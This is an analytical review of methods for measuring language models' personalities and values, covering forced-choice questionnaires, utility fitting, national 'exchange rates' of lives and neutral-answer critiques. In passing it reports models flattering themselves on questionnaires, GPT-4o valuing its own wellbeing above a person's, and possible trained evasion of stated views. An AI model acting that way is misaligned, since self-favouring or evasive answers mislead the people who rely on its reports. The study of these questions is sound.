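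Flattering answers can also be true. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 on conscientiousness, compared with 3.55 for people, and 2.11 on neuroticism, compared with 3.04. It scored higher than people on openness and agreeableness and almost the same on extraversion. Companies train chatbots to be careful and polite, so some of these scores may be accurate. To separate accuracy from flattery, a researcher needs questions whose answers are all equally flattering.

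### Thirty pairs with no obviously better answer

When people choose which of two statements describes them better, faking is much harder if both statements are equally admirable or equally embarrassing. If the choice is between "I am kind" and "I am lazy", anyone can see which answer makes the better impression.

For *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji built a questionnaire that pairs personality statements by how desirable they sound. They started with 98 Big Five statements and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each characteristic is for an adult, from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable). Each model rated every statement 30 times, and the researchers averaged the results.

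An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs. The two statements in a pair had to measure different traits, each trait had to appear 12 times, and each combination of two traits had to appear in three pairs. Within those limits, the program first made the largest gap in desirability as small as possible and then minimised the sum of the squared gaps. The largest gap was 0.18 points and the average was 0.03. These are four of the pairs:

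| First statement | Second statement | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all people equally (agreeableness) | Complete tasks successfully (conscientiousness) | 9.00 and 9.00 |
| Do things according to a plan (conscientiousness) | Have a vivid imagination (openness) | 7.93 and 7.93 |
| Am exacting in my work (conscientiousness) | Have a rich vocabulary (openness) | 7.92 and 7.80 |
| Find it difficult to get down to work (low conscientiousness) | Get stressed out easily (neuroticism) | 1.95 and 1.93 |

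Two language models rated how desirable each statement sounds, so the pairs are matched only as well as those ratings are accurate. The two models agreed almost perfectly with each other, and on a separate list of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's. But nobody checked the ratings of the 98 statements against human judgement. The scale also stops at 9.00, so two statements can both get that rating even if people would find one of them more desirable.

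GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro later took the test themselves. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because a model trying to impress can only follow its own idea of what is impressive, but it means the pairs may suit these two models better than the other seven. The ratings are also about what is desirable in an adult person. In a coding assistant, working to a plan may be more desirable than having a vivid imagination.

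### From choices to comparable scores

The obvious way to score a paired questionnaire is to count how often the respondent picks each trait. Suppose ten pairs each set a statement about kindness against one about diligence. Ana is very kind and nearly as diligent, and picks kindness six times. Ben is unkind and lazy, but slightly less unkind than lazy, and also picks kindness six times. Both score 6 for kindness and 4 for diligence, even though Ana is much kinder and more diligent than Ben.

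The two scores always add up to 10, so a gain on one trait is a loss on the other. Psychologists call such scores *ipsative*. They also distort the relationships between traits. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012) explain in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* that if the scores on $k$ traits have equal variances and a constant sum, their average correlation must be

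$$\bar r = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

When every respondent's trait scores must add up to the same total, the average correlation between traits is −1 for two traits and −0.25 for five, whatever the respondents are like. In people, agreeableness and conscientiousness correlate at about +0.43, according to the figures that Okada and colleagues used to create their personas.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares blame the scoring, not the questions. Their alternative is *Thurstonian item response theory*, which builds on a 1927 theory of comparison by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that every statement has some appeal, or *utility*, for the respondent, who picks the statement with more of it. The version that Okada and colleagues used sets the utility of statement $j$ for respondent $i$ at

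$$\mu_{ij} = a_j\,\theta_{i,t(j)}$$

where $\theta_{i,t(j)}$ is the respondent's level of the trait that the statement measures, and $a_j$ is how strongly the statement reflects that trait. For a reverse-keyed statement, $a_j$ is negative. The answer to pair $p$ depends on the difference between the right-hand and left-hand utilities:

$$\eta_{ip} = \frac{\mu_{i,R_p}-\mu_{i,L_p}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The higher $\eta_{ip}$ is, the more likely the respondent is to choose a point further right on the 7-point scale. Dividing by $\sqrt 2$ keeps the spread of the differences similar to that of single utilities. A statistical program then finds the trait levels, statement strengths and cut-offs between scale points that together best fit all the answers.

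An example shows how differences can reveal absolute levels. Ana has a level of +1 on both traits, Ben has −1 on both, and every statement has a strength of 1, or −1 if it is reverse-keyed.

| Left statement | Right statement | $\eta$ for Ana | $\eta$ for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am kind | I work hard | 0 | 0 |
| I am kind | I leave work unfinished | −1.41 (picks left) | +1.41 (picks right) |

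The first pair shows only which trait is stronger within each person, but the second separates Ana from Ben. Together, the two pairs determine both trait levels. Statements of unequal strength also help. If "I work hard" had a strength of 2, Ana would lean towards it by 0.71 and Ben would lean away from it by the same amount. In simulations described in *How Item Response Theory can solve problems of ipsative data*, Brown found that the method recovers traits well if the questionnaire follows the recommended design guidelines.

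The more informative pair is also easier to fake, because "I am kind" clearly sounds better than "I leave work unfinished". A questionnaire that matches statements for desirability has to leave out such pairs.

### Honest answers and good impressions

In December 2025, Okada and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played the same 50 invented people. The researchers drew a Big Five profile for each person at random, with trait correlations typical of humans, and turned it into a short description using phrases like "very" and "a bit". This meant they knew which scores an accurate questionnaire should produce.

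Every persona answered the same 60 statements in two formats, as separate 7-point Likert items and as 30 pairs. It did so once under an instruction to be as honest as possible and once under an instruction to give a really good impression. For each trait $t$, the researchers calculated how far every persona's score moved between the two instructions and divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes:

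$$\Delta_{i,t} = \hat\theta_{i,t}^{\text{ good impression}} - \hat\theta_{i,t}^{\text{ honest}} \qquad\qquad d_t = g_t\,\frac{\bar\Delta_t}{\mathrm{SD}(\Delta_{i,t})}$$

The multiplier $g_t$ is −1 for neuroticism and +1 for the other traits, so a positive $d_t$ always means a more flattering profile.

On the Likert items, all nine models shifted their answers in the flattering direction on all five traits when told to impress, by amounts similar to those found in people told to fake. On the matched pairs, most models shifted their answers much less, and often hardly at all, though some still made their personas look noticeably better.

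The pairs recovered the personas somewhat less accurately than the Likert items did. For most models, the estimated profiles correlated less strongly with the true ones when pairs were used, though the correlation usually stayed above 0.5, which the researchers consider acceptable. The pairs were at a disadvantage because they produced 30 answers per persona, compared with 60 for the Likert format.

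The smaller number of answers may also have made the pairs seem more effective at reducing flattering self-descriptions. Fewer answers make each score noisier, which increases the standard deviation in the formula and lowers $d_t$ even if the average change is the same. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the average profiles of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also changed much less with pairs.

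A more serious problem follows from the way the pairs are built. In all 30, either both statements point towards the desirable end of their traits or both point towards the undesirable end, if low neuroticism counts as desirable. Suppose that a model told to impress improves its persona by the same amount $c$ on all five traits. In a pair of flattering statements with strengths $a_L$ and $a_R$, $\eta$ then changes by

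$$\frac{(a_R-a_L)\,c}{\sqrt 2}$$

which is zero if the two strengths are equal. The pairs can therefore barely register an equal improvement on every trait, and on the Likert items the good-impression instruction improved every trait. This protects the scores from flattery, but it also hides real differences. Someone who truly is kinder, calmer, more diligent, more sociable and more curious than average will look much like an average person, which probably explains part of the loss in recovery.

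The average change can also miss distortion that affects personas in opposite directions. If a model told to impress saw no better answer in any pair, it would always choose "about the same". A very conscientious persona's score would then fall towards the average, and a careless one's would rise. These changes would cancel, so $d_t$ would be zero even though the answers no longer described either persona. Checking for this requires the correlation between the answers given under the good-impression instruction and the true profiles, but the published trade-off between flattery and recovery uses the honest condition.

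Instructing a model to impress shows how far it can bend its answers when asked, but is weak evidence about the default bias that Salecha and colleagues observed. If a model already makes its persona look good when told to be honest, subtracting the honest score removes that bias from the result. A direct test of the default bias would present the matched pairs one at a time and then twenty at a time, without any instruction to impress.

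### Asking models about themselves

Results from personas don't show what a model would say about itself. In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked six models to judge how similar 120 statements were to their nature as an AI. In the Likert version, the models rated each statement from 1 to 7. In the other version, they ranked three statements at a time, each from a different trait, and the researchers presented every group in all six possible orders.

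The rankings appeared to be more consistent. The table shows the consistency index for each format, where 1 is the maximum.

| Model | Ranking three statements | Likert |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

But the two columns measure different things. The Likert index compares forward-keyed items with recoded reverse-keyed ones, so it falls when a model agrees with everything, but a model that answers 4, the midpoint, to every item gets a perfect 1. The ranking index measures how often a model puts two statements in the same order when the group is rearranged. It can't fall below 0.5, and a model that ranked at random would average about 0.66, so GLM's 0.78 is closer to chance than to perfect consistency. The ranking index shows that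 the order of the statements had little effect on the larger models' rankings, but it doesn't show that ranking is more reliable than rating.

The models scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism in both formats. Extraversion was low to moderate on the Likert items and much lower in the rankings. Li and colleagues suggest that social desirability inflated the Likert score and that the lower figure is closer to the truth, since a model doesn't go to parties or have friends.

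The scoring could also have caused the drop. A statement ranked first earned +1, second 0 and last −1, with the signs reversed for reverse-keyed statements. If a group contains only forward-keyed statements, the points always sum to zero. A moderately extraverted model that ranked the conscientiousness and agreeableness statements above the extraversion one would then lose points on extraversion. Thurstonian scoring might have separated the two explanations, but Li and colleagues didn't use it.

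They also matched statements much more loosely than Okada and colleagues did. Statements in the same group could differ by up to two points on a 10-point desirability scale, so a model could still easily pick the more flattering one.

Comparisons introduce their own biases, such as a tendency to pick the first statement. Didenko and colleagues cite a warning by McClendon, a survey methodologist, that forced-choice formats may replace one response effect with another. To counter the tendency to pick the first statement, Li and colleagues averaged over every order of the statements, and Okada and colleagues randomised which statement appeared on the left.

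Changing the response format doesn't always change the findings. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and either chose one of three ways of handling emotions or rated how likely it was to use each from 1 to 5. The correlations between personality and strategy were largely the same. In both formats, more conscientious characters were less likely to express their feelings genuinely. This agreement doesn't rule out a desirability bias in the ratings, though, because correlations across characters stay the same if every character's ratings shift toward the more desirable answers by the same amount.

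## Choices between outcomes, with and without a neutral answer

Paired choices can be about the world as well as the respondent. A researcher can ask a model whether it would rather receive a kayak or see global poverty fall by 10%. Repeating this for hundreds of outcomes lets the researcher work out what the model values and by how much. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this with 23 models in *Utility Engineering* (2025) and concluded that the larger ones have coherent values, some of them alarming. In their best-known result, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Soon afterwards, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell gave GPT-4o similar choices with a "no preference" option, which it chose every time.

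### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and required the reply "A" or "B". They generally asked about each pair ten times in each order, at temperature 1, and counted how often the model chose each outcome. A model that always answered "A" would therefore be counted as choosing each outcome half the time.

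They then fitted a Thurstonian model like the one used for paired personality statements. Each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The respondent picks $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$P_{xy} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A program adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the researchers asked about roughly 9,000 of them, favouring pairs whose utilities looked close.

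The best evidence for coherence is that GPT-4o's utilities predicted its choice in 92.0% of the pairs that the program hadn't used for fitting. The figure was 50.3% for a simulated respondent that answered at random. Accuracy rose with the models' general ability, and circular preferences (x over y, y over z, but z over x) fell below 1% in the largest models. A respondent that made up a new opinion for every question couldn't produce these results.

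The utilities also predicted other answers. More capable models gave a gamble a value closer to the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options "Red" and "Blue", or put long software logs before the question. Few of the personality questionnaires have passed so many checks, but all these variations still required the model to choose one of the options.

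### From utilities to exchange rates

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people from each of 11 countries and fitted a curve to the utilities:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

The slope $a_X$ measures how much the utility rises with the number of people $N$. Since $\ln 1 = 0$, $b_X$ is the utility of saving one person from country $X$. An exchange rate says how many people from country $i$ have the same utility as a given number from country $j$. If both countries have the same slope $a$, the rate is

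$$\frac{N_i}{N_j} = e^{(b_j-b_i)/a}$$

In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, Arctotherium summarises GPT-4o's ranking of lives by nationality, from most to least valued, as Nigerians, Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans, with one Nigerian life worth about 20 American ones. Using the same method, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

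These ratios don't necessarily reflect very strong preferences. The formula compares the effect of nationality with the effect of numbers, so a model whose choices depend little on the numbers can have an enormous exchange rate even if it only slightly favours one country over another. For example, if the denominator in the choice formula is 1 and one life is at stake on each side, a rate of ten to one means that the model picks the favoured country 99% of the time with a slope of 1, but 59% of the time with a slope of 0.1.

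Coherence across all 500 outcomes also doesn't guarantee that small differences between countries mean much. A model can reliably prefer less poverty to an asteroid impact and still have no settled view about whether to save a German or an Italian. The prompt also describes the options as "observations about the state of the world" and doesn't say that choosing one prevents the other, so a model could take the question to be which piece of news is more welcome. It could then prefer to hear that patients in a poor country have recovered without being willing to let ten Americans die to save them.

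### "No preference" in every pair

Khan and colleagues used the same 11 countries but put one life on each side. GPT-4o rated its preference between saving a person from country A and one from country B. One scale had five points, from "strongly prefer Option A" to "strongly prefer Option B", with "no preference" in the middle. The other, a no-neutral scale, left out the middle answer. The researchers ran every pair in both orders, three times each, at temperature 1, for 330 ratings per scale. They then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each country.

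GPT-4o ranked the countries on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale it chose "no preference" for every pair, so every country scored exactly 0.50.

Khan and colleagues point out that they averaged ratings and didn't refit the exchange rates, so this isn't a full replication. Even so, the five-point answers conflict with a rate of ten to one, if they reflect the model's actual preferences. In the curve above, the utility of one life is $b_X$, so a model that is indifferent between one life in each of any two countries has the same $b_X$ for every country, and its exchange rate at that point is one to one. The answers don't show what happens with larger numbers, because the slopes could still differ.

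Unless the four-point ranking came from chance variation between runs, something about the countries affected the answers. A bias toward one position can't explain the ranking by itself, because averaging over both orders would have cancelled it.

Both results could be right if GPT-4o has a lean too small for it to mention. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in average utility, $s$ the denominator in the choice formula, and $\tau$ the smallest difference that the respondent will report as a preference. The probability of a neutral answer is then

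$$P(\text{neutral}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\tau-\Delta}{s}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{-\tau-\Delta}{s}\right)$$

With $\Delta = 0.5$, $s = 1$ and $\tau = 3$, the model picks the favoured country 69% of the time when it has to choose, but gives a neutral answer 99% of the time when it can. On this account, the four-point scale detects a lean, and the five-point scale shows that the model doesn't treat that lean as a preference worth stating. A headline about ten lives for one leaves out the model's neutral answers on the five-point scale.

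Khan and colleagues always put "no preference" third of the five answers, even when they reversed the countries. They also included no pairs with an obviously better side, such as ten lives against one, so their result can't rule out that GPT-4o would have chosen the middle answer for almost anything.

### Whether "always A" already means "no preference"

In response to the complaint that their questions left no room for neutrality, Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference by always giving the same letter, whichever order the options came in. GPT-4o answered A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. For GPT-4o the letter was usually A, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was B. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into 50–50, and the fitted utilities then predicted the models' other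 choices much better.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that position matters most when the options are close. It gave models pairs of investments in both orders and counted how often they picked the same position twice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one investment was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% where the two options had equal estimated utility. The 42% figure alone doesn't establish a position habit, since choosing at random would give the same position twice half the time. But either behaviour suggests that the content wasn't deciding the choice.

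This evidence doesn't establish that the repeated letter is a learned way of showing indifference. An ordinary bias towards A would produce the same pattern, because it would determine the answer in close choices but not when preferences are strong. Averaging over the order of the options would improve the fit in that case too. A 50–50 result between $3,000 and a car means GPT-4o is indifferent if answering A signals neutrality, but if A is a bias, GPT-4o may have a moderate preference that the bias overrides.

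The argument gives Mazeika and colleagues a good reply to Khan and colleagues about the exchange rates. GPT-4o could have shown indifference between countries by repeating a letter, and the unequal rates mean that it often didn't. But this reply assumes that a model with no preference chooses by position. It might instead choose by a faint association with the words "Nigeria" and "United States", and the results would look just like a preference.

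### Reordered opinion scales and cover letters

Khan and colleagues varied several features of their questions besides the neutral option. They tested these other features on five models, mostly from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They first asked 180 opinion questions with four-point scales, such as how important religion is in one's life. They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", and separately asked for the answer in words instead of a number.

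All five models changed their answers significantly when the format changed. These shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a four-point scale, where one step is a third of the length, a shift of 0.114 is equivalent to moving one step in the same direction on just over a third of the questions. A study that places a model nearer to Japan than to Brazil could therefore get a different result by listing the answer options in reverse order.

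The cover-letter experiment had models evaluate job applicants' letters rather than state opinions. GPT-4o first rewrote the letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, along six cultural dimensions. The models then either compared the two versions directly or rated each separately, in which case the researchers took the difference between the ratings as the preference.

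The two methods gave significantly different results on three of the six dimensions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the shifts were 0.17 for indulgence versus restraint, 0.10 for uncertainty avoidance, and 0.08 for masculinity versus femininity. The other three shifts, of 0.03 to 0.05, could have been chance. The effects are modest, and people also judge things differently side by side than one at a time. Changing the number of points on the rating scale also had small effects, though they were significant on five dimensions.

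Asking for a short explanation had far larger effects on some dimensions, up to 0.77 for long-term versus short-term orientation, and almost none on attitudes to hierarchy. The models were told to explain before rating, but the answer template put the rating first, so it is unclear how many reasoned before choosing.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could make the models answer like people from a particular country. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between models and countries was 6.14 times the average distance between one country and another. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because each country's position is an average over many people who disagree. A single citizen would probably also be further from the national averages than those averages are from each other.

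Last, they tested whether similarity on a few cultural dimensions predicts similarity on the rest. Groups of countries based on only one or two dimensions were hardly better than chance, both in the models' answers and in the human data. So a researcher who finds that a model resembles a country on individualism can't infer much about the model's other values, and the same limit applies to inferences about people.

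### Sixteen values with "equal" and "it depends" allowed

The 11-country result concerns one model and one sensitive subject. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) offered neutral answers to 24 models on a wider range of questions. Each question asked which of two values should take priority when they conflict, drawing on 16 values such as privacy, truthfulness and creativity. A model could choose either value, answer that they were equally important, or answer that it depended on the situation. Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of answers were neutral. Forcing a choice would have turned all of these neutral answers into preferences.

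The researchers also gave the models 3,000 detailed dilemmas, each with two possible actions that serve different values. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the rejected one. From these wins and losses, the researchers ranked the values using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They correlated this "revealed" ranking with the "stated" ranking from the abstract questions.

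| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers | Two answers | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Two answers | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The rise in the middle row suggests that the models mostly gave neutral answers where they had little preference to report. Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers before ranking the values, and the remaining answers predicted the models' choices in the dilemmas better. If models had given neutral answers regardless of how strongly they leaned, dropping them would have removed good data along with bad and made the ranking noisier. The wording may also have contributed to the rise, because the baseline reproduced an earlier protocol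 whose prompts were less uniform.

The bottom row is harder to interpret because dropping weak answers to the dilemmas eliminated the correlation, when the same logic predicts that it should have helped. Some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, which left too few answers for a stable ranking of 16 values. The researchers could have kept the neutral answers and fitted a model that allows ties, like the one with the threshold $\tau$ above.

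Option order could also have inflated the rates of neutral answers. Mahajan and colleagues swapped the order of the two values but always listed "equal" as option C and "it depends" as option D. Rupprecht and colleagues had found that chat models choose an option more often when it comes last.

### One, two, three or six courses of action

The number of substantive options can matter as much as whether a neutral one is offered. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) gave nine models, all now outdated, 1,079 everyday dilemmas. Each came with six courses of action, one for each foundation in moral foundations theory, a psychological theory. In one dilemma, a manager learns that the company's software exposes users' personal data. The caring action is to warn the users at once, and the loyal one is to fix the flaw within the team first.

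The researchers asked whether a model would take a single action, yes or no, and also had it choose between two, three or all six actions. They randomised the order of the options. Each action's share of the choices has to fall as options are added, so only the ranks can be compared. The table gives GPT-4o's percentages.

| Foundation | Accepts the action on its own | Chooses it from all six |
|---|---|---|
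| Care | 91 | 29 |
| Sanctity | 83 | 7 |
| Liberty | 77 | 18 |
| Authority | 76 | 9 |
| Fairness | 68 | 33 |
| Loyalty | 44 | 4 |

Fairness rose from fifth place to first, and sanctity fell from second to fifth. Llama 3 70B changed differently, with authority tied for fourth place when the model judged actions one at a time but first among six. Jotautaitė and colleagues conclude that the models' moral preferences aren't robust.

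Asking whether someone would accept an action is different from asking them to choose it over five others, though, because they may be willing to do any of the six and still have a favourite. Answers to the yes-or-no version can also reflect a habit of agreeing. GPT-4 accepted at least 62% of the actions for every foundation, while Claude 3 accepted as few as 16% for loyalty.

A better test of consistency is whether two foundations keep their order when other options join them. In GPT-4o, they didn't. It preferred care to fairness 60% of the time when those were the only two options, but chose fairness more often than care from all six. Even so, a perfectly consistent respondent could produce these figures. Suppose its rankings in ten dilemmas are as follows:

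| Number of dilemmas | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fairness | Care | Liberty |
| 3 | Care | Fairness | Liberty |
| 3 | Liberty | Care | Fairness |

When GPT-4o chooses only between care and fairness, it picks care in six of ten dilemmas. With all the options available, it picks fairness in four, care in three and liberty in three. The same effect occurs in elections, where a candidate who would beat each rival head to head can lose a vote with many candidates. A researcher would have to compare the answers within each dilemma to show that the model contradicts itself, but the totals do show that whether GPT-4o puts fairness first depends on how many options it has.

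### Indifference or trained evasion

A neutral answer may mean that the model has no preference, or that its training taught it not to state one. The two readings lead to different predictions:

| What the researcher does | If the model is indifferent | If the model is evading |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the neutral option | Choices split evenly once both orders are averaged | The same side keeps winning |
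| Compares topics | Neutral answers appear wherever options are close | Neutral answers appear on sensitive topics, close or not |

Like a concealed political leaning, a preference that the model is hiding should persist when the question is reworded and show up in tasks that don't ask for an opinion. Another test is to improve one of the outcomes. A truly indifferent respondent should then choose the improved outcome, whichever one it is.

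GPT-4o's answers about countries are inconsistent with complete indifference, because they produced a ranking both in the two-option choices and on the four-point scale. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) report evidence of evasion in another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then concrete ones on the same theme. Claude stayed neutral on about 84% of the general questions, even though the prompt required one of two answers, but it chose in concrete scenarios. They attribute this to shallow training that helps the model avoid criticism.

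A respondent could reasonably decline a general question and still answer a particular one. Whether one life may be sacrificed for five, for example, depends on the case, so declining the general question need not mean hiding anything. In some pairs, the two questions also differ in substance. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, while in the matching scenario the model plays Peter or Kate and is asked which of two people it likes.

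Timoneda's six systems fit the evasion column better, because all of them took sides on pineapple pizza but several almost never did on abortion. The 16-value results fit the indifference column better, because the neutral answers seemed to occur where preferences were weaker. Both mechanisms can operate in the same model.

A third reading, usually overlooked in the debate, is that a neutral answer can be a considered judgement that overrides a first reaction. A person can feel more for a neighbour than for a stranger abroad and sincerely believe that their lives are worth the same. That person would choose the neighbour if a pollster forced a quick choice, but could answer "no preference" without being indifferent or evasive. GPT-4o's two sets of answers look much like this. Neither scale can show which set would guide the model in a real decision, because that is a question about behaviour.

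### Replies and later tests

In the version published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025, Mazeika and colleagues added a comparison with random answers and moved the exchange rates to an appendix. The comparison answers the objection that the choices are noise, but it doesn't address the lack of a neutral option, since the main experiments still allow only A or B. The researchers acknowledge that models deny ranking one group's lives above another's when asked directly, but they treat the exchange rates as more revealing, which amounts to the evasion reading.

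Others have kept the two-option format. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities in the same way, presenting the options in both orders, and counted each unusable reply as half a vote for each option. This records a refusal as indifference, although it could equally come from a model that strongly favors one option. The study also sensibly checked whether saving more members of a group gets a higher utility than saving fewer. If a model fails this check, its exchange rates between groups mean little.

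*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control (2026)* contains a design that could distinguish a model's own lean from a misunderstanding of the prompt. The prompt describes a user and states that the user is indifferent between two alternatives, such as vivid and muted finishes. The model then sees the same alternatives under three instructions, which ask it to report what the description says, to pick one, or to pick with an "indifferent" answer available. The neutral answer is correct because the prompt states the indifference. If a model can report the indifference but still favours muted finishes when it has to pick, the forced format has presented the model's own association as the user's preference.

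Arctotherium applied a method similar to that of Mazeika and colleagues to race and sex in newer models. In a comment on a copy of the post, *Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates*, one reader suggested that the models respond to how favourable each label sounds in their training data. This is easy to test, because it predicts that "mother" and "father" will be valued much more equally than "men" and "women", and that "American with German ancestry" will rank well above "White". If changing the label changes the exchange rate that much, the rate reflects the model's response to the wording rather than the value it places on the people described.

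## Choices in which one outcome is made better or worse

A model that prefers outcome A to outcome B should still prefer A if A gets better and B stays the same. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models follow this rule, using outcomes from the utility-fitting study by Mazeika and colleagues.

If a model prefers the improved version, A⁺, to A, and A to B, but also prefers B to A⁺, its preferences form a cycle:

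$$A^+ \succ A \succ B \succ A^+$$

No set of utilities can describe these choices, because A⁺ would need a higher utility than itself. Ajayi and colleagues argue that people can't trust an agent that chooses this way, since its choice in one case doesn't predict what it will do when the same reasons become stronger.

### A hundred ladders with seven tiers

The researchers narrowed the original 510 outcomes to 146, dropping outcomes such as sums of money and laws that either pass or don't. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three worse and three better versions of each remaining outcome by changing a single quality. Together with the original, these form a ladder of seven tiers from T1 (worst) to T7 (best), with the original at T4. MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, a slide presentation from the researchers' lab, shows a ladder in which the original outcome is a human being happy for ten minutes. At T1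 the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and at T7 they feel a more intense happiness than they have ever known.

GPT-5.5 checked the ladders by comparing the tiers two at a time, sorting all seven from a shuffled list, and judging whether each step changed only the intended quality. One hundred ladders passed all three checks.

Each tested model then chose between every tier and 30 fixed comparison outcomes, such as saving one alligator from death. It made each choice 20 times, ten in each order, at temperature zero. The tier's *win rate* is the share of those trials in which the model picked it. The seven win rates against one comparison outcome form a curve, so each model produced 3,000 curves. A curve has *strict monotonicity* if the win rate never falls from one tier to the next:

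$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \cdots \le p_7$$

Here are one curve that passes and one that fails:

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | T7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | **0.45** | 0.75 | 0.90 |

In the failing curve, the model picked T4 in ten trials but T5, the better outcome, in only nine. In a real example, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, an open model, chose between outcomes on the happiness ladder and saving the alligator. The ladder outcomes' win rate fell from T3 to T4 and again from T6 to T7.

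### Results for 16 configurations

The table gives the percentage of curves that never fall and the percentage with a statistically significant upward trend. The second percentage can include curves with small dips, but it excludes flat curves.

| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Upward trend, off | Upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
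| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8 | – | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | – | 81.5 | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2 | – | 83.6 | – |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1 | – | 87.4 | – |

On average, 59.5% of curves never fell. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more coherent preferences, but that pattern did not hold here. GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the standard GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning, and two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters were about as coherent as the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, makes the small one more coherent. They didn't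 test this, and GPT-5.4 was the only family they tested in several sizes.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) offers contrary evidence. It had 20 models choose between two questions and then answer the one they chose. More capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67, but some of this came from position bias, which also produces cycles. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and a rank-based version was no longer significant. For choices between work tasks, there was no clear relationship between capability and cycles after the same exclusion. The two studies can both be right, because a model may rank very different questions consistently and still respond inconsistently to small improvements in one outcome.

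### What a failed curve means

Ties count as passes, which greatly raises the odds that a curve passes by chance. A model that always answered "A" would win exactly half the trials at every tier and so pass all 3,000 curves. A score of 60% looks far better than chance if ties are ignored, because seven win rates that had nothing to do with the tiers and never tied would come out in rising order once in 7! = 5,040 times.

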